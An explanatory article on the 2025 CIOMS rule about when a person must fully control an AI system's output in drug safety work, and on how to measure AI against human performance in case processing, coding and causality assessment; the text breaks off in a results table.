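# When a person must keep full control of an AI system's output

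## What does the rule say, and where does it come from?

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines. Its modern form dates from the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s. The World Health Organization (WHO) then set up a programme in 1968 for countries to share these reports. Today, drug companies, regulators and national monitoring centres do this work. They increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of it, so they have to settle which decisions a person must still make.

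One rule comes from *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a Geneva organisation whose working groups have written guidance on drug safety since the 1980s. Under this rule, an organisation must consider giving part of the work to a person, who then has full control of the final output, when AI cannot match people at the task, when a case is complex or ambiguous, or when the risks are unacceptably high.

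### One case report, from receipt to signal

Suppose a hospital doctor writes to a manufacturer that a patient developed jaundice two weeks after starting a new medicine for high blood pressure. This is an adverse event, which means any medical problem that occurs after a patient takes a medicine, whatever the cause. CIOMS calls an event an adverse reaction only if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the medicine caused it. Much of drug safety work is finding out whether a reported event is an adverse reaction.

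Staff at the company first check that the letter contains the minimum information for a case report and decide how urgently to handle it. They also look for duplicates, because the patient's pharmacist may have reported the same jaundice, and the illness would then be counted twice. During data entry, they copy the patient's age and sex, the suspect medicine and the outcome into fixed fields and keep the rest of the story as free text. They also code the event by replacing the doctor's words with a term from a standard dictionary such as MedDRA, so that "turned yellow" and "jaundice" are counted together. The report then goes through a quality review.

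In the medical assessment, assessors decide whether the event was serious and whether the medicine caused it. "Serious" is a regulatory category that includes deaths and hospital admissions, among other outcomes. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* that assessors judge causation by weighing the timing, whether the problem came back when the patient took the medicine again, other possible explanations, and what pharmacologists know about the drug. Gallstones or a viral infection would be obvious alternative explanations for the jaundice. Wu and three co-authors, all at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), class this as expert judgement and point out that nobody has yet managed to write all of it down as steps a computer could follow.

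The company then sends the report to the authorities, who add it to a large collection such as the FDA's adverse event database or VigiBase, the WHO's global database. A single case of jaundice proves very little, so analysts look for signals, which are hints of a new or changed risk. One method is to search for pairs of medicine and event that are reported together more often than expected from the rest of the database. If jaundice and the blood pressure medicine form such a pair, specialists check the finding against clinical trials, the literature and further studies. This may lead to a new warning on the label or a letter to doctors. An early mistake can affect the result, because a report with the wrong code is left out of the count where it belongs.

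AI has uses at nearly every one of these steps. According to CIOMS, simple rule-based systems for signal detection have been in use since the late 1990s, and some organisations have routinely used AI to find duplicates since at least the 2010s. Developers have also built systems that code events, pull facts out of free text, translate reports and remove patients' names, though much of this work remains experimental. The pressure to automate comes largely from the volume of case reports. On its page about *Working Group XIV*, which wrote the report, CIOMS attributes the recent push to the unprecedented number of case reports during the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns.

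### The wording of the rule

The rule is a single sentence in section 4.2.3 of the CIOMS report, in a passage about monitoring AI systems after deployment. It applies when a system's standalone performance is suboptimal, for example because it cannot match established human performance, when a case is complex or ambiguous, or when the associated risks are unacceptably high. In these situations, "one or more manual process steps must be considered", in which a human is "fully in control of the final output".

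Standalone performance means how well the system does when nobody corrects it, so a company cannot answer the first condition by showing that its software and reviewers do well together. Established human performance means the measured accuracy of the people, or the manual process, now doing the task. Because of the "e.g.", falling short of that accuracy is only one example of suboptimal performance. Software could match a poor manual process and still not be good enough for the task.

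The conditions are joined by "or", so any one of them is enough. Software that codes events more accurately than the staff did still comes under the rule if an error could have unacceptable consequences. The conditions also depend on different things. Performance depends on the system and the task, and a company can measure it before deployment. Ambiguity varies from case to case, so a person or a piece of software has to notice it during the work. Risk depends on what people will do with the output, so two companies with identical software could legitimately reach different conclusions about where they need a person.

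The sentence may require very little manual work, since "one or more" steps can mean one. For the jaundice report, a company might let software fill in the fields and propose a code, and leave the causality decision to a physician. The sentence doesn't support the idea that a person must redo everything the machine has done.

The rule requires an organisation only to *consider* a manual step, not to introduce or keep one. A company that weighs the option, writes down its reasons and decides against it has complied with the letter of the rule. The description of the step itself is stricter, because "fully in control" requires more than signing off on the AI's answer. The person must determine the result and be able to reach it without accepting what the system proposed.

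A system that meets none of the three conditions still needs oversight. CIOMS recommends continuing to monitor a system even if it no longer learns and has outperformed humans in validation, in case its performance declines. After every modification, reviewers should prioritize samples relevant to the change.

The sentence was different half a year earlier, in the draft of CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) that went out for public comment on 1 May 2025. It really had only one condition, suboptimal standalone performance, with failure to match people and unacceptably high risk given in brackets as examples. Treating high risk as an example of poor performance was odd, since high stakes do not make a system perform badly. Read literally, the sentence also left out the most awkward case, a system that performs well in a use where errors are intolerable. It did not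 mention complex or ambiguous cases.

The final text makes risk a separate condition and adds ambiguity as a new one, so the rule is wider than it was in the draft. It is no firmer, because the wording "must be considered" did not change.

The group's reason for the change is unclear. The minutes of its last meeting, on 8 September 2025, summarise how each chapter dealt with the public comments but do not explain the change (CIOMS, 2025). On a related matter, they record that some commentators asked for a more detailed, nearly prescriptive chapter on risk, and that the group declined.

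### In the loop, on the loop, in command

CIOMS describes the ways people can oversee AI with three terms from the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle. For example, software might propose a code for each report, which a member of staff can change before it enters the database. *Human-on-the-loop* gives the system more autonomy. People can intervene in its design and monitor its operation, for example by checking a sample of last week's codes, but they do not handle every report. *Human-in-command* means that people oversee the system as a whole, including its social, legal and ethical effects. They decide whether, when and how to use it, and they can preserve the ability to override it.

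One project can involve all three. In a CIOMS example, people exercise command when they decide to build a system. Experts who help define its purpose or assemble its test data are on the loop, as are those who later carry out quality checks. If the finished system is only semi-automated, a person is also in the loop during daily operation.

The working group acknowledges that the boundaries between these terms vary between sources, and they vary even within its own report. The chapter on oversight defines human-on-the-loop through design and monitoring, as above, but the executive summary also uses the term for a machine that returns a result which a human then checks. A reviewer who looks at every output could therefore be on the loop by the summary's definition and in the loop by the chapter's. Anyone who finds one of these labels in a company's documents would do well to ask what the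 person actually does.

None of the three terms means full control, either. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene. A reviewer who may change any code but in practice approves four hundred codes an hour can intervene, but can hardly be said to determine the output.

Alongside these categories, CIOMS describes a continuum that runs from AI only preparing material for a person to assess, to a nearly fully automated system whose quality a person checks. In between are systems that pass difficult cases to a specialist. Where a process should sit depends on the complexity of the task, the risks of poor output, the type of AI and its performance. The conditions in the rule correspond to three of these factors, and can be read as marking where a process should move towards the end where a person makes the assessment. CIOMS covers the fourth factor, the type of AI, in a separate warning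 about generative systems, whose output varies from run to run and can be convincing but false.

### The reasons behind it

Organisations buy AI largely to save labour, and every human check reduces that saving. CIOMS treats the balance between saving labour and checking output as the starting point for quality assurance. It takes a guiding maxim from Ball and Dal Pan (2022), *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, an opinion article on whether AI was ready to process and evaluate the case reports sent to the FDA. As CIOMS words it, experts should ideally not do work a machine can do well, and machines should not do badly what an expert can do well.

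The first half of the maxim is an argument for automation, since a company that keeps people on tasks that software handles reliably is wasting scarce expertise. The second half is roughly the rule's condition about human performance. The maxim doesn't cover work that experts and machines both do poorly, which may well include some of the ambiguous cases. It also doesn't cover a system that makes fewer mistakes than people but whose rare mistake could hide a dangerous reaction.

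The working group relies on other grounds for those situations. It wants human monitoring to be proportional to the potential impact of an unnoticed error. It also appeals to accountability and to human autonomy, which in its view requires that people remain in control of AI systems. CIOMS had warned on its web page that automation that pursues only efficiency and financial targets could remove the value people add, and with it the particular strength of a reporting system designed for judging causality in individual cases.

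CIOMS concedes that human review alone does not guarantee accurate output, and it warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. Reviewers are also more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones, so a more accurate system can be harder to check. If review were dependable, having someone approve the AI's output would be enough, and there would be less reason to ask for a person *fully* in control.

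CIOMS states that some human oversight is always necessary, but also that an organisation should justify having no human in or on the loop with a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. These statements are consistent if human-in-command is the minimum, so that people may withdraw from individual decisions and even from routine monitoring, but somebody still answers for the choice to use the system. A company that rejects a manual step under the rule but checks a sample of outputs every month does not need this justification, because it still has a human on the loop.

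It is unclear how long this reasoning will hold. Ball returned to the subject with Wu and colleagues after large language models had changed what software can do with free text. The 2022 article had found full automation unrealistic. The newer one keeps final decisions under human oversight but describes parts of its argument as specific to the time of writing. The CIOMS working group suggests, in its chapter on the future, that a human in the loop may be insufficient for highly complex or very high-risk uses, and that in other settings human oversight may lose relevance as AI becomes better than people at reviewing data.

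### Who wrote it, and what authority it has

Working Group XIV first met in Geneva in May 2022, before generative AI was widely available, and CIOMS published the finished report on 4 December 2025. The report's membership list includes 25 people from pharmaceutical companies, 18 from regulators, five from other national and international organisations, three from universities and six listed under CIOMS itself. The regulators included the European Medicines Agency and authorities in the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Brazil. The list includes no one from the FDA, though several FDA employees commented on the draft.

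The people who agreed on the sentence work largely for the companies that must carry out drug safety work and for the authorities that supervise them, which gives the sentence practical weight. This may also help to explain a phrase like "must be considered", which both sides could accept. The group, however, says it avoided detailed rules because AI changes so fast that they would soon be out of date.

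The report is guidance and creates no legal duty. Under its disclaimer, the authors alone are responsible for its views, which do not necessarily represent those of their employers, so the involvement of 18 regulatory staff does not mean their agencies approved it. But earlier CIOMS reports helped shape the standard way of reporting adverse events, and Wu and colleagues already list this one among the high-level principles now emerging for AI in medicines.

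The CIOMS guidance is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only collecting, organising, analysing and communicating case reports, and tools closely tied to that work, such as those for searching safety databases. It does not cover epidemiological studies of medicines that are not based on case reports.

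## How do you show that an AI system performs worse than people?

To apply the rule's performance condition, an organisation needs one figure for the AI's standalone performance and one for established human performance. Both figures must cover the same kind of cases, and the correct answers must come from an independent source. The organisation also has to decide in advance how large a shortfall it would accept. CIOMS explains many of these steps in its chapter on validity, but neither that chapter nor the one on oversight gives a figure for how close a system must come to "match" people.

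### Defining the task and measuring the current process

A company can't test a task as vague as "finding serious reports". It first has to settle whether the system will read letters from patients as well as doctors, in which languages and about which products, because a test result holds only for cases like those in the test. For signal detection, CIOMS prefers a test on past safety signals to one on reactions already on the label, since reporting patterns differ between the two. *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation*, a simulation study of harmful drug combinations, suggests that a test on common events alone would rank detection methods differently from a test on rare ones.

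The company can then measure its current process by drawing a random sample of finished cases, having other qualified people redo them without seeing the original answers, and counting the differences. Published error rates vary too much for the company to guess its own safely. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a meta-analysis of 84 papers, reports error rates of 6.57% when staff extracted data from medical records, 0.29% when they entered data once, and 0.14% when they entered it twice. Case processing involves reading a doctor's letter and deciding what belongs in each field, which is more like extracting data from a record than like typing, so 6.57% is probably the better guide.

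Error rates also depend on the unit counted. At one of the four sites in *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, staff made errors in 2.12% of fields, but 44% of patients' records contained at least one error. At another site, the figures were 0.015% of fields and 8% of records. If a company compared the share of its software's reports that contain an error with the share of fields its staff get wrong, the software would look far worse even if both were equally accurate.

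A low average error rate can also hide errors in the places that matter most for drug safety. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that checkers found 36 errors in 7,686 key data points from a cancer trial, a rate of 0.47%. But 30 of the 36 concerned the reporting of serious adverse events, which amounts to 5% of the trial's 571 such events.

There is less evidence on coding. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a 2012 review, found only one study that compared coders. Two coders chose different standard terms for 12% of the events, and experts judged 8% of the coding medically inaccurate. *Quality of Reports on Drug Toxicity in Eudravigilance* describes basic errors in finished case reports from the European Union's database, such as listing the disease under treatment as an adverse event, though only one physician did the scoring.

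### Recall, precision and F1

Testers usually describe performance on a yes-or-no task with these measures:

recall = true cases found ÷ all true cases

precision = true cases found ÷ all cases flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are serious, and a system flags 120 reports, 90 of them correctly. Its recall is 90%, its precision 75% and its F1 about 0.82. A system with 75% recall and 90% precision has the same F1 but misses 25 serious reports instead of 10. F1 gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, but the two are rarely equally bad when the reports are serious.

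CIOMS therefore advises organisations to balance recall and precision according to how serious each kind of error is. They can usually adjust the balance by changing the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. When looking for duplicate reports, an organisation might set a low threshold if a person will check every suspected pair, and a higher one if software will remove reports automatically.

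Recall and precision can be measured for people too. If the AI finds more of the serious reports than the staff do but also raises more false alarms, somebody has to decide which difference matters more, and should do so before seeing the results.

### Rare events

Much of what drug safety staff look for is rare, and duplicate reports are an extreme case. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of the reports in a database of one million have a single duplicate, a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 10 million chance of being duplicates. Software that labelled every pair as distinct would be correct for 99.99999% of pairs but would find no duplicates.

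Since a random sample would contain almost no duplicates, testers often add known ones to the test set. This can badly distort precision. For example, a system might find 90% of duplicates and wrongly flag one in a million of the other pairs. On a test set of 500 duplicates and 500 other pairs, it would flag 450 duplicates and almost certainly nothing else, so its precision would look perfect. In the real database, 10 million pairs contain one duplicate on average. Among that many pairs, the system would find an average of 0.9 duplicates and raise about ten false alarms, so its precision would be about 8%.

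Enriching a test set with duplicates can also inflate recall, because the duplicates testers find tend to be the easy ones. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Noren, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) lists unrealistic proportions and a lack of difficult cases among the pitfalls of testing on rare events.

One solution is to measure precision and recall on different data. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) did this for VigiBase in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. They fed random pairs of drug reports to their new duplicate detector until it had flagged 100 pairs, which took 20.5 billion comparisons. A doctor on the team judged 54 of the 100 to be real duplicates, so precision was 54%, give or take ten points. They could not tell from this sample how many duplicates the software had missed, because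 nobody could read the billions of pairs it had not flagged.

To measure recall, the team mainly used duplicates that authorities in the United States, Britain, Spain and the Netherlands had supplied or helped to identify. The detector found between 40% and 86% of them, depending on the collection. A developer who reported only the most favourable collection could have claimed twice the recall of the least favourable one. CIOMS also warns that testers must replace or extend a sample of flagged pairs when they modify the system, because the sample is tied to the system that flagged them.

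### When the staff wrote the answer key

The answers that testers treat as correct are called the reference standard. In drug safety, these answers often come from people who did the same task in the past, which creates the hardest problem in comparing an AI system with people.

Suppose a company tests coding software against the codes that its staff gave to 1,000 old events. The staff score 100% because their own codes are the answer key. If 80 of those codes were medically wrong, in line with the 8% in the coding review, software that coded every event correctly would score 92%, while software that copied all the staff's codes, including the mistakes, would score 100%. No system can outscore the staff on this test, and one that scores lower may be worse or better than they are. If the developers also trained the software on old codes, it may have learned some of the errors that the test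 rewards.

CIOMS accepts old human answers as a reference standard if the company clarifies the categories and leaves out answers that followed outdated rules. This removes some errors, but the staff still score 100% because their own answers are the reference. To measure the staff's accuracy, the company needs new reference answers and must mark both the staff's original answers and the AI's against them.

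Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, show how to build such a standard for a difficult task, judging whether a medicine caused an event. Three experts assessed 337 drug-event pairs without seeing one another's answers. The majority answer became the standard, and a fourth expert decided cases without a majority. Before starting, the experts had to reach a minimum level of agreement on practice cases. They missed it on the first five, discussed how to read the criteria, and reached it on the next five. CIOMS recommends that assessors doing this work have a written guideline and preferably not know which AI model they are helping to test.

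With an independent standard, software can score better than an earlier human result. In *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports*, researchers used a language model to find reports on child suicides. They compared its output with an official manual count of 37 reports and with a new, blinded review of 146 reports by clinicians. The clinicians could confirm cases that the software found but the official count had missed.

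The standard can also be based on better information. National authorities often know more about a patient than VigiBase contains, so they can confirm duplicates that nobody could recognise from VigiBase alone. Barrett and colleagues point out that even a person could not find every duplicate confirmed this way using only VigiBase. They also mention an evaluation in which their earlier software detected some duplicates that human assessors, overwhelmed by false alarms, had misclassified.

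Neither remedy is always available. Experts who test a signal detection system cannot forget the signals that later became famous. CIOMS also acknowledges that a reference standard may be hard to obtain if people and AI together are meant to outperform unaided experts.

### How far experts agree

A majority vote produces an answer even when the experts hardly agree, so testers should report the agreement too. The usual measure is kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

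kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two assessors each call 90% of reports non-serious, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

Experts agree far more on some tasks than on others. Two annotators in *Generalizability of machine learning methods in detecting adverse drug events* marked up the same clinical notes. Their agreement, measured as an F-score, was 99% on drug names and 95% on adverse events, but only 71% on which drug was linked to which event.

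Judgements about causation are especially inconsistent. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), pairs drawn from four experienced raters assessed 48 cases. With the WHO's method, which leaves much to judgement, the two raters chose the same category in 34 cases, for a kappa of 0.61. With the Liverpool tool, a flowchart of explicit questions, they agreed in 22, for a kappa of 0.27. Whichever method they used, one rater favoured "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely". *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* reports that when the Liverpool tool's developers tried an older questionnaire on 40 cases, agreement between pairs of assessors ranged from 43% to 93%.

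Senior reviewers can disagree too. *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* compared two teams that each included senior pharmacists and physicians. The kappa between the teams was 0.24 on whether a drug had harmed the patient and 0.19 on causality, although individual assessors were consistent with themselves. On severity, for which the teams had explicit definitions, it was 0.85. The paper also cites earlier evidence that discussion improves agreement within a pair of reviewers but not between pairs.

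This limits what a well-prepared panel can establish. The experts in Ha's study reached a kappa of 0.762, and those in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* reached 0.75 by the same procedure, which shows that people who had practised together applied the criteria in much the same way. Another panel might have settled on a different reading of the criteria and given the same AI a different score.

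Agreement scores can also mislead when they measure different things. In Ha's study, the best model reached a kappa of 0.641 against the experts' majority vote, while individual experts reached 0.762 against one another. The gap does not measure the AI's shortfall, because the model was compared with a joint verdict and the experts were compared with individuals. *Supporting the classification of patients in public hospitals in Chile* came closer to a fair comparison by scoring each of three experts against the panel's answers, which gave F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96. These scores probably still overstate the experts' performance, because each expert had helped to decide the answers. Scoring each expert against a panel of other people would remove that advantage.

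### How much worse is too much?

Suppose a company has a sound reference standard and two separate random samples, each of 1,000 reports known to be serious. People find 95% in their sample, and the AI finds 94% in the other. The AI is one percentage point behind, but chance affects both results. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, is:

(0.94 − 0.95) ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000 + 0.94 × 0.06/1,000)

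This gives a range of about −3 to +1 points, which includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. The data are still compatible with a system that is almost three points worse than people, so a supplier can't use them to claim that the system performs as well. Small tests rarely find significant differences, so treating a non-significant result as proof of equal performance would reward companies for testing too little.

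A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the shortfall is tolerable. The company sets a margin in advance, say 2 points, and the system passes only if the entire interval lies above −2. With 1,000 reports in each sample, the system fails. The company has not shown that the AI is worse than people either, so the result is inconclusive.

With 5,000 reports in each sample and the same percentages, the interval narrows to about −1.9 to −0.1. The whole interval is now above −2, so the system is non-inferior, but it is also below zero, so the system is measurably worse than people. Both are true because "non-inferior" only means that the shortfall is smaller than the company agreed to accept.

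The CIOMS text doesn't make clear how strictly to read "matches", so it is uncertain whether such a system matches established human performance. Draft Annex 22, proposed EU guidance on AI in medicines manufacturing, is stricter and allows no loss of performance. After the inconclusive test with 1,000 reports, the cautious choice is to treat the system as not matching human performance and consider the manual step.

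The margin is easier to judge as a number of missed reports. If people catch 95% of serious reports and the AI catches 94%, then out of 100,000 serious reports people miss 5,000 and the AI misses 6,000, which is a fifth more. A 2-point margin would permit 7,000 misses. The company should be able to justify the number it permits by explaining what happens to a report after it is missed. If the company chooses the margin after seeing the results, it can make any system pass.

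Giving people and the AI the same reports can save a lot of work. If people miss 50 of 1,000 reports and the AI misses 60, including 45 that people also miss, their results differ on only 20 reports. The interval for the difference is again about −1.9 to −0.1 percentage points, as narrow as with two separate samples of 5,000. The saving is smaller if people and the AI tend to miss different reports.

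Calculating the sample size in advance doesn't help if the study has the wrong target. Ha and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 292 assessments to distinguish a kappa of 0.50 from one of 0.30. That could establish moderate agreement with experts, which is a much lower standard than matching them.

### New cases and subgroups

A system may do well on a test because its developers adjusted it to the test cases. CIOMS therefore wants them to finalize all design decisions before they first open the test set. It also warns that the training and test cases may cover the same few drugs, while the system will have to handle many others.

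Cases that did not exist during development offer better protection. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* first tested its system on old records, then ran it silently for three months on 884 new clinical notes. Two people annotated the first 102 notes and reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether an event was present. A research assistant annotated the rest alone, so most of the reference standard depended on one person.

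Good overall results can hide a failure in one group. The earlier VigiBase duplicate detector, which assumed the same reporting patterns worldwide, had a precision of 41% in Barrett's main test. But in each of two African countries, none of the 15 flagged pairs that the doctor checked was a real duplicate. In one of these countries, removing all suspected duplicates would have cut the number of reports from 19,042 to 13,363. Fifteen pairs per country are too few for a precise estimate, as the team acknowledges. Still, the new version did much better on samples of the same size, with 6 real duplicates in one country and 13 in the other.

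People's accuracy may also vary between languages, products and offices, so the company should compare AI and staff within each important group. If the AI performs worse than staff only on reports from one country, a manual step for that country may be enough.

### Which people are the right comparison?

General standards for AI testing call for a description of the human comparison but don't specify which comparison to use. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of quality criteria for AI benchmarks, calls for stating whether the human score comes from average people or experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI can do in chemistry and biology, also calls for the number of people and any important differences between their test and the AI's. Such differences can be large in drug safety, where an assessor given ten cases and plenty of time may do far better than the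 same person under a normal workload.

Since the CIOMS rule refers to established performance, an AI that takes over one worker's step should be compared with the average worker under normal conditions. Specialists may not do the routine parts of the job much better than nonspecialists. In *Can nonclinicians classify medication discrepancies as accurately as clinical pharmacists?*, research assistants agreed well with a pharmacist overall, at 0.81 on a scale similar to kappa. But agreement fell to 0.31 for the category "other", so an average over all cases would have hidden where the pharmacist's judgement differed from theirs.

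Comparing the AI with the best expert sets a higher standard than the current process meets, and could lead a company to keep a manual process that is worse than the software. The top scorer in a test was probably also a little lucky. The comparison makes more sense for cases the company would send to that expert, such as an unusual liver injury.

The fairest comparison is often with the whole human process, including its second check. Suppose one worker finds 90% of serious reports and a checker finds half of those the worker missed, so together they find 95%. An AI that finds 94% does better than the worker alone but worse than the two people together. If the AI's answers will go straight into the database, the company should compare it with the 95%, because the AI will replace both the worker and the second check.

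If the checker stays, the company can compare the AI with the worker it replaces, but it should also test the whole new process. If the checker caught half of the reports the AI missed, the new process would find 97%. But the checker may catch fewer, because the AI may miss different reports from those a person would miss, and the checker may trust it too much. If the checker caught only one in six, the new process would find 95%, the same as the old one.

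## On which drug safety tasks does AI match people today?

In published tests, AI has scored about as well as people on one narrow task, naming the drug most likely to have caused an adverse event. The people in that test were pharmacy students. On broader questions of causality, recent models do well on clear cases but badly on borderline ones. For most other tasks, testers have measured how much time AI saves or how often it agrees with an answer key, but not how well staff do on the same cases.

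### Data extraction

In a trial that CIOMS describes as use case A, one drug company tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, on copying facts from incoming documents into the fields of a case report. Software first put the documents into a uniform format and removed personal details. GPT-4 then filled in a template that listed the fields and gave hints about where to find each fact. For fields that allow only certain values, software matched GPT-4's answer to the permitted list. Reviewers saw a copy of the source document with the extracted terms highlighted.

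The company scored GPT-4 by how well its entries matched the expected ones. Scores varied by field, from 85% to 100% for reports from clinical studies and from 60% to 100% for reports from patient support programmes, in which a company helps patients use its medicine. For reports from the scientific literature, scores ranged from 67% to 100%, but there were too few of these reports for a firm conclusion.

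The company also randomly assigned four experienced professionals to process cases either entirely by hand or with fields GPT-4 had already filled in. Starting from GPT-4's entries saved an estimated 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes per case. On average, GPT-4 extracted 69.4 data points per case, of which 2.4 needed correction.

That is a correction rate of about 3.5%, which seems inconsistent with match scores as low as 60%. Perhaps only a few fields scored so badly, or harmless differences in wording lowered the match scores. The professionals may also have missed some errors and so left them uncorrected.

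The trial compared the two ways of working on time, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 matched people. The abstract of the original study, *How LLMs Can Advance Safety Case Intake* (Roemming, Hauben and colleagues, 2025), gives no error rate for the manual process, and neither does CIOMS. The meta-analysis figure for extraction from medical records can't be used instead, because it comes from different documents and counts errors that checkers found in finished work, whereas the 3.5% counts corrections made along the way. The company could have compared accuracy fairly cheaply by having someone else check the finished cases from both groups against the source documents.

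The company kept a person checking every extraction. This was sensible under the rule, because the company had no figure for human performance that could rule out the performance condition. A field that the AI extracts correctly only 60% of the time may well count as suboptimal anyway, however well staff do on it.

Newer projects apply language models to scientific articles, which companies must search for possible case reports. In *From Text to Signal*, Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues evaluate AI agents that look for the four elements of a valid case: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. The agents save quotations that support each element so that a person can verify it. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues at the drug company GSK want to reduce the reading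 that reviewers still do mostly by hand. The evidence is thin, as the systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* counts only four core studies on screening articles and retrieving safety documents or data. In one of them, performance varied substantially with the model and the prompt.

### Seriousness and coding

Judging whether an event was serious should be one of the easier tasks for software, because it depends largely on a set list of outcomes. But no published test seems to compare a current model with safety staff on this task.

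CIOMS describes an unpublished failure from practice. An AI system for sorting reports was missing some serious cases involving over-the-counter medicines. Safety specialists examined the system with LIME, a method for finding which parts of a text most influenced a model's answer, and found that it relied on the name of the drug. It had learned that over-the-counter medicines are unlikely to cause serious events, apparently because its training data contained too few serious cases involving them. The developers could then choose another model, correct the training data or make the system ignore drug names.

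There are no error rates for this system or for the staff, so the system may have been better than people overall. But its errors were more concentrated than human errors usually are. It overlooked serious events in one group of products, where a dangerous reaction could have gone unnoticed for as long as the software ran, whereas a tired assessor might overlook a hospital admission in any report.

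Human performance at coding events in MedDRA is better documented than AI performance, because of the 2012 coding review. *Task as Context Prompting for Accurate Medical Symptom Coding* (2025) proposes a way of prompting language models to code symptoms. To compare a model fairly with human coders, experts would need to judge both sets of codes without knowing which came from the model.

### Narratives and summaries

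A case report usually contains a narrative, a prose account of what happened to the patient. Safety staff also write summaries that draw on many documents, for example when a regulator asks what a company knows about a particular risk.

An organisation represented in the CIOMS working group built a research assistant (use case G) for this second kind of work. An employee types a question, and the software searches hundreds of thousands of internal safety documents for relevant passages. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series then writes an answer from those passages. When someone asked about the European Medicines Agency's requirements for urgent reporting, the tool produced tables of the requirements and gave the source documents.

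Use case G doesn't show that AI matches people at summarising, because the organisation collected no formal metrics and published no figure for either the tool or an employee doing the same search unaided. Users checked the answers and judged that the tool retrieved the right information and summarised it accurately. The organisation also says that answers became more accurate when it moved to newer models. The users' checks probably missed cases where the search failed to find an important document, because readers can compare a summary with the passages it cites but will rarely notice that a document is missing.

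Errors in the text itself can be hard to spot too. *Trust but Verify*, a paper on lessons from drug safety assessment at the FDA, warns that a language model's summary of case reports could look like careful analysis and still be full of errors. For instance, a model might write a sentence that links a drug to an outcome in the usual way but leaves out clinical knowledge that an expert would consider. This was a prediction about language models in general, not a measurement, but a smooth style would make a reviewer's job harder.

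Bayer's French drug safety team tested a tool based on ChatGPT for documenting cases. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* reports that the tool saved time over a four-month study of 122 cases. But to apply the rule, a company needs to compare how many facts the tool and its staff omit, invent or get wrong in their narratives.

### Naming the suspect drug

The best recent comparison with people is *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*. It asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 to name the drug most likely to have caused the adverse event in each of 50 FDA reports from 2024. Experts set the reference answers but could not name a suspect drug in five reports, which left 45.

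In 86.7% to 91.1% of cases, two versions of each model named a drug that the experts had accepted. Four fifth-year pharmacy students averaged 87.2%. They had been trained in the method and could use drug databases but not language models. The drug marked as the primary suspect in the original FDA report was among the experts' choices in only 77.8% of cases.

Neither human figure is quite the one the rule requires, which is the performance of safety staff under normal working conditions. One figure comes from students. The other, the original marking, is closer because the existing process produced it. But whoever chose the suspect drug may have known things about the patient that were never entered in the database, so some of the apparent mistakes could reflect better information.

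The scoring was also generous, because experts accepted more than one drug in 28 of the 45 reports, and as many as six in one, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. The models' confidence intervals were calculated as if five runs on the same 45 reports were 225 separate cases, which makes the scores look more certain than they are. The study is reasonable evidence that these models can do the task about as well as trained students, but it is too small to show that they do it better.

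### Causality assessment

Choosing the most likely suspect among a patient's drugs is easier than deciding how likely that drug is to have caused the event. For example, one drug may be the obvious suspect for a rash that an infection caused.

Use case E in the CIOMS report describes an attempt from 2022, before large language models dominated this research. The researchers built a Bayesian network, a model that combines evidence using probabilities. They based its structure on CASCADE, a decision tree they had developed with experienced drug safety physicians. The tree's questions include whether the event is already on the drug's label and whether the timing is plausible. They trained the network on 50,000 cases from a company's safety database and tested it on 20,000 others.

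The network found 90% of the drug-event pairs that medical experts had judged to be causally related. Of the pairs it classed as related, the experts had classed 77.8% the same way. A second network, which learned its structure from the data instead of using the physicians' tree, did worse.

Use case E scored the network against the experts' earlier judgements, so it has no human score to compare with these results. The researchers tested only solicited reports, which companies receive through organised programmes, and considered automation less risky for these reports. They had too little outside data to test the network on drugs and events missing from the company's database.

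Ha and colleagues tested much newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google DeepMind. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, matching the experts in 80.4% of assessments. This is less impressive given that the experts classed 61% of the pairs as "unlikely", so a program that always gave that answer would have matched them that often. The weakest combination of model and prompt did worse than that, at 58.3%.

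Gemini 2.5 Flash's results differed greatly between the WHO's categories:

| Experts' category | Number of pairs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 92% | 70% |
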